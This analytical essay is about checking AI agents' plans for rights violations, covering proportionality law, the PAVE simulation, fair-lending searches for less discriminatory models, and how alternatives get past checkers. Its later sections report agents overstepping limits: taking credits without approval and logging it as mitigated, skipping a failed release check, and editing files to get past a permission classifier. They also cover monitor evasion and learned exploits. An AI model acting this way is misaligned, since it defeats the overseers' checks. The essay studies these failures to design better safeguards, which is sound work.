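Courts face the same choice when a government interferes with a right that isn't absolute, such as the right to privacy. Many use a *proportionality* test. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court set out four questions. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right? Does the measure help to achieve it? Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the aim too much? Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people whose right it limits?

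The third question is the test of *necessity*. In its strictest form, an alternative counts only if it is as effective as the flagged plan. The plan fills 12 flats, A fills 10 and B fills 9, so neither alternative would make reading the records unnecessary. The plan would then go on to the fourth question, where it could still fail because two more flats are a small gain for examining 200 people's health. Under the UK version, a court could accept the loss of two flats and reject the plan at the third question.

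The result of the necessity test depends on which options the court or the agent compares. If C, which infers illness from pharmacy payments, is slightly less intrusive than the flagged plan, which reads whole medical records, then the flagged plan is unnecessary, since both fill 12 flats. But that doesn't justify C, which has to pass the same test against A and B. A poor search for options makes almost any infringement look necessary. For example, an agent that has considered only the flagged plan and D will find the flagged plan necessary because D fills no flats.

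### PAVE: a necessity test inside an agent

In May 2026, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built a similar test into simulated people. Language models control the characters, who live in a small town with traffic lights and occasional fires. Before a character breaks a rule, the model gives the situation a legitimacy score from 1 to 100, based on three questions:

- Necessity: would obeying the rule cause real harm?
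- Proportionality: is the violation the minimum action needed?
- Absence of alternatives: is there a way to get the same outcome without breaking the rule?

The character must obey a rule if the score for breaking it is below the character's threshold. In one run, Carlos has a threshold of 65. Before a fire, the score for breaking a rule is 8. When a fire starts two squares away, the score for going the wrong way down a one-way street rises to 91, so he may go. After the fire is out, it falls to 11. Even when the score is above his threshold, he may break only the rule that blocks his escape. He can't take a parked bicycle, for example, because the fire doesn't justify taking someone else's property.

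Yehia and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no gate and with ordinary simulated characters, all using GPT-4o.

| Share of opportunities | Full PAVE | No gate | Ordinary characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late characters jaywalk after seeing others do it | 4% | 39% | 58% |
| Characters break unrelated rules during a fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Characters obey a traffic officer during a fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |

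The gate clearly makes a difference, but it doesn't make the characters passive. With the full system, they broke traffic rules to escape the fire at 81% of opportunities, compared with 12% for ordinary characters, some of whom queued at a red light while the café burned.

However, the instructions to the model include worked examples that closely match the tests. One gives a legitimacy score of 92 for running a red light when a fire of severity 95 is two squares away, and the test fire also starts at severity 95. The instructions also rule out time pressure and other people's behaviour as justifications for a violation, which is the answer to the jaywalking test. The results show that the model can apply these examples, but not that it can judge necessity in an unfamiliar case. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities.

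Three other features would have to change before a rights checker could use this design. First, each character's threshold comes from its personality, ranging from 40 for a fashion designer who trusts her own judgement to 75 for a retired teacher who respects rules. That makes sense in a simulation of human behaviour, but an applicant's privacy shouldn't depend on whether the association's agent has a cautious personality. Second, none of the three questions covers how badly the violation would affect someone else. A checker would need to ask this too, since a court would consider it when weighing benefits against harm. Third, PAVE instructs the model to compare the score with the threshold, but ordinary code should do this.

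### When every option infringes a right

If people have only negative rights, an agent that hasn't started anything can avoid infringing them by doing nothing. But promises and duties of care can require the agent to act. Suppose the association has mistakenly signed leases with two families for the same flat, starting on the same day. Whichever family moves in, the association breaks its promise to the other. If it leaves the flat empty while it investigates, it breaks both promises.

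Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict because no plan satisfies all the agent's values. They suggest finding the sets of values that the agent can satisfy together and giving up as few values as possible. This rules out leaving the flat empty, but it doesn't determine which family should get it. Ranking the promises doesn't either, unless one is more important than the other. Rosen and colleagues' method can't represent two equal claims, because every norm must have its own rank. The association needs another reason to choose one family, such as that family having nowhere else to sleep, or it can hold a lottery.

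Counting infringements is also a poor way to choose between actions when the infringements differ in seriousness. Grandi and colleagues point out that, without priority levels, killing someone and leaving a door open each break one rule. Neufeld's normative supervisor has a similar problem when it falls back on the action that violates as little of its rule set as possible.

The family that loses the flat still has a claim to compensation, such as a hotel room and the next suitable flat. The association could also give up part of its goal by offering them one of the 12 vacant flats, which would leave 11 for the waiting list. This would move some of the loss to an applicant who would wait longer, but she had no lease, so the association would break no promise to her.

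A plan should include compensation from the start, but compensation shouldn't make an avoidable infringement acceptable. If it did, a wealthy landlord could justify reading anyone's records by paying that person afterwards.

Limiting how much of the goal an agent may give up can produce the same result. Kolker and colleagues' planner can apply such a limit, which they call a budget. It discards every plan that exceeds the limit, then chooses the least objectionable of the rest. They introduced this partly so that an ethical investment agent wouldn't give away all its money. But if the housing association allowed a loss of only one flat, the planner would discard A, B and D and have to choose between the flagged plan and C. A budget is safe only if the planner first removes the plans that violate someone's rights.

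Doing nothing can harm people even when it infringes no one's rights. Under D, 12 households spend longer in temporary housing, with relatives, or on the street. A checker that reviews only proposed actions won't flag this, so the agent's goal has to include the harm caused by delay. The agent should at least tell the person who takes over how many households are waiting and the deadline.

### When moral theories disagree

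The people responsible for a system may also disagree about which moral theory should guide it. Kolker and colleagues' planner can give several theories equal rank and look for the plan that is least open to objection. It uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggests imagining each possible outcome of a decision and looking back on the decision from there.

An objection to a plan counts only if, by one of the theories, another plan could have turned out better and the agent had reason to expect that it would. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. Someone can object to the beauty product because the company missed a chance to save lives. They can't make that objection if the company does the research and fails, because research was still the better choice at the time. The planner adds up the objections to each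 outcome, multiplies each sum by the outcome's probability and picks the plan with the lowest total.

In a simple version of Hal's case, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his delivery, so his chance of surviving without insulin is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he takes Carla's, he has a 75% chance of surviving, but she has a 25% chance of dying.

Kolker and colleagues ran a longer version with different risks. When the planner ranked Hal's and Carla's welfare equally, it had Hal take the insulin, with an objection score of 0.109. The score wasn't zero, probably because Hal might take the insulin and die anyway. Adding a rule against stealing raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the plan. With a rule that allowed stealing if Hal compensated Carla, he left the larger of two sums of money and the score was 0.147. This score doesn't show how much compensation helped, because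 that run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's.

The method gives an answer even when every theory produces some objection, whereas Svegliato and colleagues' approach returns no policy if none satisfies the constraint. But the total depends on how people list the theories. Two versions of the same theory can each produce an objection, so a group could gain influence by splitting its view in two. The number of outcomes can also grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

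## The search for less discriminatory lending models

For years, lenders in the United States have searched for alternatives to flagged models. A bank typically uses a statistical model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. If tests show that the model approves far fewer women than men, the bank may look for another model that predicts repayment about as well and has a smaller approval gap. Here, the team that builds the model is the proposer, the fair lending team that tests it is the checker, and the substitute is called a *less discriminatory alternative*.

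This kind of flag concerns a rule that decides thousands of applications. The evidence is statistical, so it may not show that any particular woman would have received a loan under a different model. One applicant's consent can't fix the problem, because the complaint is about how the model treats a group.

### Three steps in court

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers renting, buying and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers credit of all kinds. Both forbid *disparate treatment*, which means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Courts have also read them as forbidding unjustified *disparate impact*, where a rule that looks neutral has worse effects on a protected group. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe three steps in a disparate impact case:

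1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice has a legitimate business justification.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same business need with less disparate impact.

The third step resembles the necessity test that courts apply when a government limits a right. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that lending cases rarely reach this step. Regulators' cases usually settle first, so there is little case law on what counts as an alternative.

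### Why a fairer model often exists

Black and colleagues argue that, contrary to a common assumption, there is no single best model for predicting repayment, and a fairer model need not be less accurate. Several models can be equally accurate overall but make their mistakes about different people, which is called *model multiplicity*.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans of the same size, and 60 people in each group would repay. The lender earns one unit of profit from each repaid loan and loses three units on each default. Three models each make the right decision about 160 of the 200 applicants, so all three are 80% accurate.

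| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Loans repaid | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 95 | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 56 | 54 | 95 | 15 | 50 |
| 3 | 76 | 74 | 115 | 35 | 10 |

Model 1 approves every man who would repay but turns down 25 of the 60 women who would. Model 2 makes as many wrong approvals and as many wrong denials as Model 1, but divides them almost evenly between men and women. The lender's profit stays the same, and the women's approval rate rises from 57% of the men's rate to 96%. Model 3 is equally accurate and treats the two groups just as evenly, but it approves so many people who default that profit falls by 80%.

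Model 2 also denies loans to twelve men who would have repaid and whom Model 1 approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. Model 2 fails because it makes 20 mistakes about men, where Model 1 made ten. To meet this definition, the lender would have to get better at predicting which women will repay, perhaps by collecting more relevant information.

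Black and colleagues claim that a less discriminatory model "almost always" exists, but don't promise a large improvement. If a model made only two mistakes, both rejections of women who would repay, moving those mistakes to men would raise the women's approval rate by just two percentage points. Developers also can't know in advance which changes will reduce the gap most, and each attempt costs money. Black and colleagues' best practical evidence is an independent monitor's review of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. The monitor found models with less disparate impact and comparable performance, even though the search covered only some of the choices involved in building a model.

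### The argument for a duty to search

Developers routinely build many versions of a model and keep the most accurate. They are unlikely to find a fairer one unless they also compare the versions for disparate impact. Rejected applicants would struggle to make this comparison because they usually lack the data, computing resources and access to the model.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, the law review version of Black and colleagues' argument, therefore proposes a legal duty to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using one that has a disparate impact. The duty would apply in lending, housing and employment. In court, it would become part of the second step, where a lender could not call its model justified without showing that it had searched for a less discriminatory one. Regulators could also require the search directly.

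One objection is that this shifts a burden the law places on plaintiffs. In a 1975 employment case, the Supreme Court said the third step was for the complaining party to show, and Congress adopted that framework for employment law in 1991. Black and colleagues answer that several federal courts in the early 1970s required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. These older rulings give the proposal some support, but Black and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet ruled on a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms.

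Another dispute is about what counts as equal performance. On the strictest reading, an alternative must be exactly as effective as the original, so a lender could reject a model that almost eliminates the gap because it is slightly less accurate. Black and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if their performance differs by less than a threshold that suits the context. They also point to legal authority suggesting that an alternative may leave the defendant somewhat worse off. But a lender that chooses its own threshold can make it so small that no alternative qualifies.

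The practical case for the duty to search seems strong even if fairer models are less common than Black and colleagues believe, because the developer already builds and compares models. If a reasonable search finds no fairer model, the lender has evidence for its defence.

### Finding the fairest model or showing that there is none

A developer who tries a hundred models and finds no improvement has not shown that none exists. Gillis and colleagues designed a method that can sometimes show this for a whole class of models. It solves the following problem:

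minimise Δ(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

Here f is a candidate model and Δ(f) is its gap between groups. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share the model turns down among people who would repay. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share it approves among people who would default. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the original model's rates, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the increases the auditor will allow, which can be zero.

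The method limits both error rates because each affects profit. If a default loses L and a repaid loan earns R, lending to someone who will repay with probability p is worthwhile when pR ≥ (1 − p)L, or p ≥ L/(L + R). If a default loses three times what a repaid loan earns, the lender should approve people with at least a 75% chance of repaying. Model 3 would fail the limit on false positives because it approves 35 of the 80 people who would default, while Model 1 approves only 15.

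Gillis and colleagues search over linear models, which multiply each fact about an applicant by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone whose total is at least zero. For each applicant in the data, a variable equals 1 if the model makes a mistake about that person and 0 if it doesn't. A solver searches for the weights that produce the smallest gap within the error limits.

As it runs, the solver tracks the smallest gap it has found and a lower bound on the gap that any linear model could achieve. When the two are equal, the solver has proved that its model is the fairest in the class. If that model hardly improves on the original, or no model meets the error limits, the auditor has evidence that there is no useful linear alternative. Many faster methods replace the count of mistakes with an approximation, so their failure to find an alternative is much weaker evidence that none exists.

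The auditor needs data on the applicants, including which group each belongs to, but needs only overall performance figures for the original model. A plaintiff could therefore run the search without seeing a model that the lender treats as a trade secret, though the applicant data may still be hard to get.

#### Results on three datasets

Gillis and colleagues tested the method on public datasets about home-equity borrowers, German loan applicants and people's incomes. They used two types of original model under three sets of conditions, for 18 audits in total. In each audit, they trained the original model on 60% of the data, searched for an alternative on another 20% (the auditing data) and tested it on the last 20%. They measured the gap as the difference between two groups' false negative rates.

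The table shows one audit of the home-equity data, in which the original model was a logistic regression. The audit compared people with and without a "thin file", meaning little credit history. A thin file isn't a protected characteristic, but lenders sometimes use it as a stand-in for one.

| | Original, auditing data | Alternative, auditing data | Original, test data | Alternative, test data |
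|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 13.9% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| False negative rate | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| False positive rate | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

The alternative closed most of the gap on both sets of data. It made fewer mistakes of both kinds on the auditing data, but on the test data both error rates were about one percentage point higher than the original's. The solver reached its one-hour limit without proving that this was the fairest linear model. It found such a proof in 14 of the 18 audits, often within minutes.

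For the German data, Gillis and colleagues concluded that there was no suitable linear alternative when the original model was a random forest. This doesn't rule out a fairer model of another type or one that uses different information. They also advise lenders to treat any alternative the method finds as a reason to improve their own model, rather than simply adopting it.

### Why the improvement may not reach new applicants

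Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model that is fairer on test data may not be fairer on new applicants. In an extreme case, a model that memorises which past borrowers repaid makes no mistakes about them but does not help a lender decide whether to lend to anyone else.

Gillis and colleagues' results show a milder form of this. On the test data, the alternative had a smaller gap than the original in 15 of 18 audits and a larger one in the other three. But by their published figures, it matched or improved on both of the original's error rates in only two audits. Some of the increases were tiny, but others would matter to a lender. In one audit of the German data, the alternative approved 28.8% of defaulters in the auditing data, slightly fewer than the original did. On the test data, it approved 62.3%, compared with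 the original's 34.4%. The auditing data for that search had only about 200 people, and the model could use 56 facts about each, so it probably fitted peculiarities of that sample.

Chance can also make a gap appear to shrink. Suppose the test data include 100 men and 100 women who would repay, and a model turns down about 20% of each. The measured gap would have a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points could easily be due to chance. A lender that compares thousands of models on the same data is likely to pick one whose measured gap is small partly by luck. It should test its final choice on data it didn't use in the search.

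*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* offers a statistical test of whether the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The "selective labels" in the title are another difficulty, since a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the original model turned down many women who would have repaid, the lender has no repayment data on them.

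### What lenders do in practice

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models. Everyone who worked at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. The study did not include small institutions or state regulators, and interviewees may have made their firms' work sound better than it was.

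Reviewers usually start with the model's inputs, rejecting any that directly record a protected characteristic or act as an obvious stand-in for one. The riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan, also undergo a disparate impact test. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. Model 1's ratio is 0.57. Lenders often have no record of applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

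Whether a model is flagged can depend on the measure used. One firm compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with past default rates, and treats the model as low risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, and a model predicts this perfectly. It would pass that firm's test and have no gap in false negatives, but its adverse impact ratio would be 0.67.

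#### How they search

Most interviewees described a "drop-one" search, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and checks the results, then repeats this for each input. Several said this no longer works well for complex models. A few firms build thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

Many firms avoid using race or sex to build fairer models because they fear that doing so would itself be illegal discrimination and lead to disparate treatment claims. To get around this, some use group data only to compare finished models.

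For the same reason, firms often keep the people who build the model away from the group data and even from the test results. One engineer said that builders were told to change the model but not what was wrong with it. They have to guess at a repair, like the housing agent that receives only the word "unsafe". Another firm gives its builders an automated tool that estimates disparities without revealing anyone's race. The firm limits how many times they can run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the hidden information.

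#### When they decline an alternative

The fair lending team usually only advises. Executives decide whether to use a fairer model and how much performance they are willing to lose, and many will accept almost no loss. Firms measure performance by accuracy, by expected losses in dollars, or by statistics that show how well the model separates people who repay from people who default. Some builders rejected a fairer model because it scored 0.49 on one of those statistics and the original scored 0.50. A former regulator said several companies accepted no loss at all, citing their interest in profit.

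Two interviewees found this inconsistent, since lenders let models get worse in other situations. One asked why a firm that tolerates a decline of 2.5% or 5% before retraining an ageing model can't tolerate the same loss to reduce disparate impact. The question is a good one because it compares the firm's standard for fairness with one it already applies for its own convenience. A firm could reply that ageing is unavoidable and it would rather not add to the loss, but then it should at least explain why the smaller loss is unacceptable.

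When a firm keeps the original model, it often writes a memo for regulators listing the alternatives it found and why it rejected them. These records are useful if the search was serious. But one engineer said that many institutions mainly want to make a convincing show of searching, and a lawyer's firm often skipped the test for standard models because it was confident it could justify them.

### The law in late 2026

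Interviewees said regular examinations by regulators did more than lawsuits to make firms search for less discriminatory models. Federal agencies have since stopped asking firms to do this. By January 2026, three banking and consumer finance regulators had removed disparate impact from their examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026). One was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under ECOA.

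In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule changing those regulations, effective 21 July. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new text, which states that ECOA does not provide for disparate impact claims. A neutral criterion is illegal only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people. On this reading, a lender could keep using Model 1 after finding Model 2 if it had no such intention. The CFPB also argues that disparate impact liability may be unconstitutional because it can require lenders to balance race and similar factors. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate impact enforcement in August.

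The CFPB's rule doesn't settle what ECOA itself forbids. Black, Bogen and colleagues note that courts have consistently read ECOA to cover disparate impact, though the Supreme Court has never decided the question. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the rule's changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

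The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other housing matters. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has its own regulation that sets out the three steps. On 14 January 2026 it proposed to delete that regulation and leave the questions to the courts, as National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) explains. Deleting it would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, which supports the CFPB's changes, therefore predicts that those changes will matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

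State laws also remain in force. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. A rejected mortgage applicant can still sue under federal law, but she would first have to discover the disparity, which federal examiners no longer look for.

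## Why an alternative that passes the check may still violate the right

A flag usually leaves the agent's goal unchanged, so the agent looks for another action that would achieve the same goal. The most effective replacement may work in nearly the same way as the flagged action and wrong the same people. The checker stops such a replacement only if it detects the violation in its new form.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

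Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, gives the general argument. Suppose a search ranks option X highest, and the programmers add a penalty to exclude it. The search then tends to settle on X′, the option most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty. The argument has three premises:

- The search still has the same goal, so whatever made X attractive makes similar options attractive.
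- The ban covers less than the right does, so some options violate the right without breaking the rule.
- Similar means serve the same goal, so at least one of those options works nearly as well as X.

In Arbital's example, a program that tries to make people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers ban heroin, and it plans to use cocaine. They ban every known drug, and it plans to invent a new one. After further bans it considers paying humans to administer heroin, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each ban works until the program considers a wider range of options.

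Something similar happened in a naval war game in the early 1980s. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed a fleet whose damaged warships swapped places with fuel ships at the rear. The organisers changed the rules to ban instant swaps. One loophole in the new rules let a damaged ship sink itself so that it no longer reduced the fleet's agility.

The argument is weak where someone can list every option. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight works in the same way. But a designer who bans one way of finding out that a person is ill can't check all the others, because nobody can list them.

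Not every agent keeps pushing towards its goal, either. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares two agents that were each 500 credits short on the same task. They needed the finance department's approval to take credits from another team. The agent using GPT-5.5 reported that it needed approval and left the task unfinished. The one using GLM-5.1 took the credits and recorded the problem as mitigated. The paper presents this pair as an illustration and draws no conclusion about how often either model behaves this way.

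In a comment on Arbital's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that reasonable designers wouldn't build a system that maximises a simple goal minus a list of penalties, because it would fail for many other reasons too. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a large range of options anyway. A weak version of his claim is enough here, because an agent that writes 20 plans and carries out the best one the checker allows is already maximising over those plans, even if nobody has written down a penalty.

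### Option C

Suppose each housing applicant has sent the association three months of bank statements to show that she can pay the rent. Under option C, the agent searches the statements for payments to pharmacies, estimates who is ill and ranks the applicants on that basis.

All three premises hold. The agent still has to rank 200 people by need, so information about illness is as useful as it was before the flag. A rule against opening medical records without consent doesn't cover bank statements. And regular payments to a pharmacy are a fairly good sign of long-term illness, so the agent can still fill all 12 flats on time.

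The applicants supplied the statements themselves, but they agreed only to a check on whether they could pay the rent. A caseworker who happens to notice a pharmacy payment has done nothing wrong, but C uses the statements to assess the applicants' health. That would be permissible only if their claim covered just the documents that doctors keep. But an applicant who objects to the association opening her medical record would also object to it finding out about her diabetes from her bank statement.

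Unlike the flagged plan, C also gives the agent false beliefs about people's health. A healthy woman who collects her father's prescriptions will look ill, and an ill man who pays in cash will look healthy. The agent would rank both of them on a false belief, and neither could correct it without knowing about it.

Banning the use of pharmacy payments wouldn't solve the problem, because the same bank statements may show taxi fares to a hospital. If the association banned bank statements altogether, the agent could buy health scores from a data broker, or it could tell applicants that they will wait longer if they keep their records private, much as Arbital's program turns to advertising.

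Arbital concludes that designers should list the strategies an agent may use rather than those it may not use. The housing agent's list might contain the declared-need forms and any records that applicants have freely agreed to share. The list would exclude C even if nobody had thought of it, but it would also exclude good ideas that nobody had thought of, such as asking a charity to write in support of applicants who want its help.

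### How often a violation gets through

The risk depends heavily on how the system chooses among the options that pass. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real oversteps and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose a rights checker has the same error rates and 30% of the candidate actions violate the right.

If the agent draws one candidate at random and it passes, the probability that it violates the right is

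0.3 × 0.17 / (0.3 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.996) ≈ 6.8%

The check has therefore cut the risk from 30% to about 7%.

Now suppose the agent generates 20 candidates, six of which violate the right, and carries out the passing candidate that best serves the goal. Suppose too that the violating candidates always serve it better, as they do in the housing figures. The agent then violates the right whenever the checker misses at least one of the six, which has a probability of

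1 − 0.83⁶ ≈ 67%

The checker is no worse than before, but the risk is about ten times as high. Searching longer raises it further, to 89% with 40 candidates, 12 of them violating. The risk is higher because candidates that violate the right tend to serve the goal better. If they didn't, taking the best candidate would be about as risky as choosing at random.

An agent that makes one proposal at a time runs a similar risk. If three successive proposals violate the right, the checker has about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of passing at least one.

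These results are sensitive to the 17% miss rate, which Anthropic estimated from only 52 cases. For the best of 20 candidates, a true miss rate of 9% would make the chance of a violation 43%, and a rate of 30% would make it 88%. Anthropic also didn't measure the rate separately for alternatives an agent offers after a denial. Those may be harder to judge, because the agent has already removed the feature the checker detected.

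The miss rate can be much higher on ambiguous cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts where the user's aim was clear but the limits of what the agent could change, or the risks involved, were not. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. With these error rates, passing the check would be almost no evidence that an action is permissible. A candidate with a 30% chance of violating the right before the check would have a 31% chance after passing it.

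Ji and colleagues made their prompts ambiguous on purpose and published in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, so their rates don't describe everyday coding. But a rights checker also faces ambiguous questions, such as whether an applicant's consent to one use of her bank statements covers another, so 17% may be optimistic for it.

### When errors are correlated

The calculations also assume that the checker's errors are independent, so missing one violation doesn't make it more likely to miss another. In practice, a checker that misses what pharmacy payments reveal will probably also miss what taxi fares to a hospital reveal. In the extreme case, it misses either all the violating candidates or none, and the chance that at least one of six gets through is 17%, the same as for a single candidate.

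That is lower than 67%, but the failures are harder to fix because every alternative that falls within the checker's blind spot passes, and checking the same proposal again doesn't help. A blind spot about health information in bank statements, for example, would still be there at the next month's allocation.

Adding a second checker is an obvious remedy. If each misses 17% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss the same one only 2.9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of r, the joint miss rate is

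0.17² + r × 0.17 × 0.83

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for language models that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset. Yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two checkers would both miss a violation 10.8% of the time, so adding the second would prevent little more than a third of the misses.

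The table shows how these assumptions change the probability that a violation gets through.

| Assumption | One random candidate that passes | Best passing candidate of 20 | Three violating attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, independent errors | 6.8% | 67% | 43% |
| One checker, correlation of 0.5 between its misses | 6.8% | 36% | 28% |
| One checker that misses all the violations or none | 6.8% | 17% | 17% |
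| Two checkers, independent errors | 1.2% | 16% | 8% |
| Two checkers, correlation of 0.56 between them | 4.4% | 50% | 29% |

The figures for a correlation of 0.5 assume that the miss rate varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a standard model for an uncertain probability. The rows for two checkers treat misses on different candidates as independent. Correlation between one checker's misses doesn't affect the first column because it involves only one candidate.

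Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. By this formula, the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and ten judges made from five smaller models, with two prompts each, are equivalent to about 3.5. The errors of a leading model and a smaller one had a correlation of only 0.07, so the two would complement each other better. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so using one as a checker might block many good alternatives.

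It also matters whether the proposer and the checker make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more similar, even when the models came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it tended to overrate the weaker ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

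*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. These experiments used test questions and comparisons of answers, not judgements about rights. If the pattern carries over, a checker may accept C because it shares the error that led the agent to propose C, and its miss rate on that agent's proposals will be higher than its average.

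### Mistakes, narrow rules and learned evasion

An alternative can pass the check and still violate the right because of an ordinary error, a rule that is narrower than the right, or an agent that has learned to favour violations the checker misses. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Forgetting is one kind of honest mistake. On a long task, an agent may replace its history with a summary to save space. In an example from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an operator asks an agent to prepare a plan for reversing a failed software release but tells it not to carry out the plan. Two runs of this task share their first two steps but diverge at the third, when one agent's summary no longer includes the constraint. Similarly, the housing agent's summary might keep the words "medical records blocked" but lose the reason. The agent could then propose C in good faith. Copying the full text of the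 flag into every summary would help prevent this.

A checker can apply a rule correctly and still miss a violation if the rule is too narrow. In Ji and colleagues' tests, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. On clean-up tasks, when the command they expected to use was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing these files. Auto mode as a whole missed 92.9% of the oversteps on those tasks. A more accurate classifier would not have caught these edits, because it never received them. The remedy is to widen the rule or review more kinds of actions.

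An agent can also learn to exploit blind spots without anyone intending it to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes reinforcement learning experiments in which some models found an exploit by chance, received a reward for it and then used it more often.

This could happen quickly. Suppose that 6.8% of the housing agent's approved proposals violate the right at the start of training, and that each round then weights each kind of approved proposal by the number of flats it fills, 12 for violating proposals and nine for the others. If the checker keeps missing the same kinds of violation, after ten rounds more than half of the approved proposals violate the right, and a miss rate measured before training would no longer describe this agent.

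The agent doesn't need a goal of its own to do any of this. Anthropic distinguishes agents that go too far in trying to help from misaligned agents, which pursue their own goals. When it introduced auto mode, it said it wasn't seeing misaligned agents in practice. In one case of an agent going too far, a check failed before a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a long-running agent acted against its instructions during internal use.

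### Learning from patches

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed that an agent should treat each ban, or patch, as an example of a wider rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and receives a new patch each time. Armstrong wants the robot to work out what the patches have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. He also asks whether an agent with enough varied patches could infer restrictions very different from any it had received.

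In the housing case, the patches might forbid the agent to use medical records, pharmacy payments or taxi fares to a hospital without permission. At least three general rules fit them:

- Don't find out about people's illnesses without their permission.
- Don't use information that comes from an outside organisation.
- Don't do anything the checker would notice and object to.

The association could show the agent that outside information isn't always banned by approving an example that uses it, such as reading the medical record of an applicant who has freely agreed. The rule about what the checker notices is much harder to eliminate. A patch exists only because someone noticed a violation, so every patch fits that rule as well as it fits the rule about illness. To tell the two apart, the agent needs examples of violations that the checker missed, which people would have to find in some other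 way, such as by auditing past allocations. Armstrong raises the related worry that an agent might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

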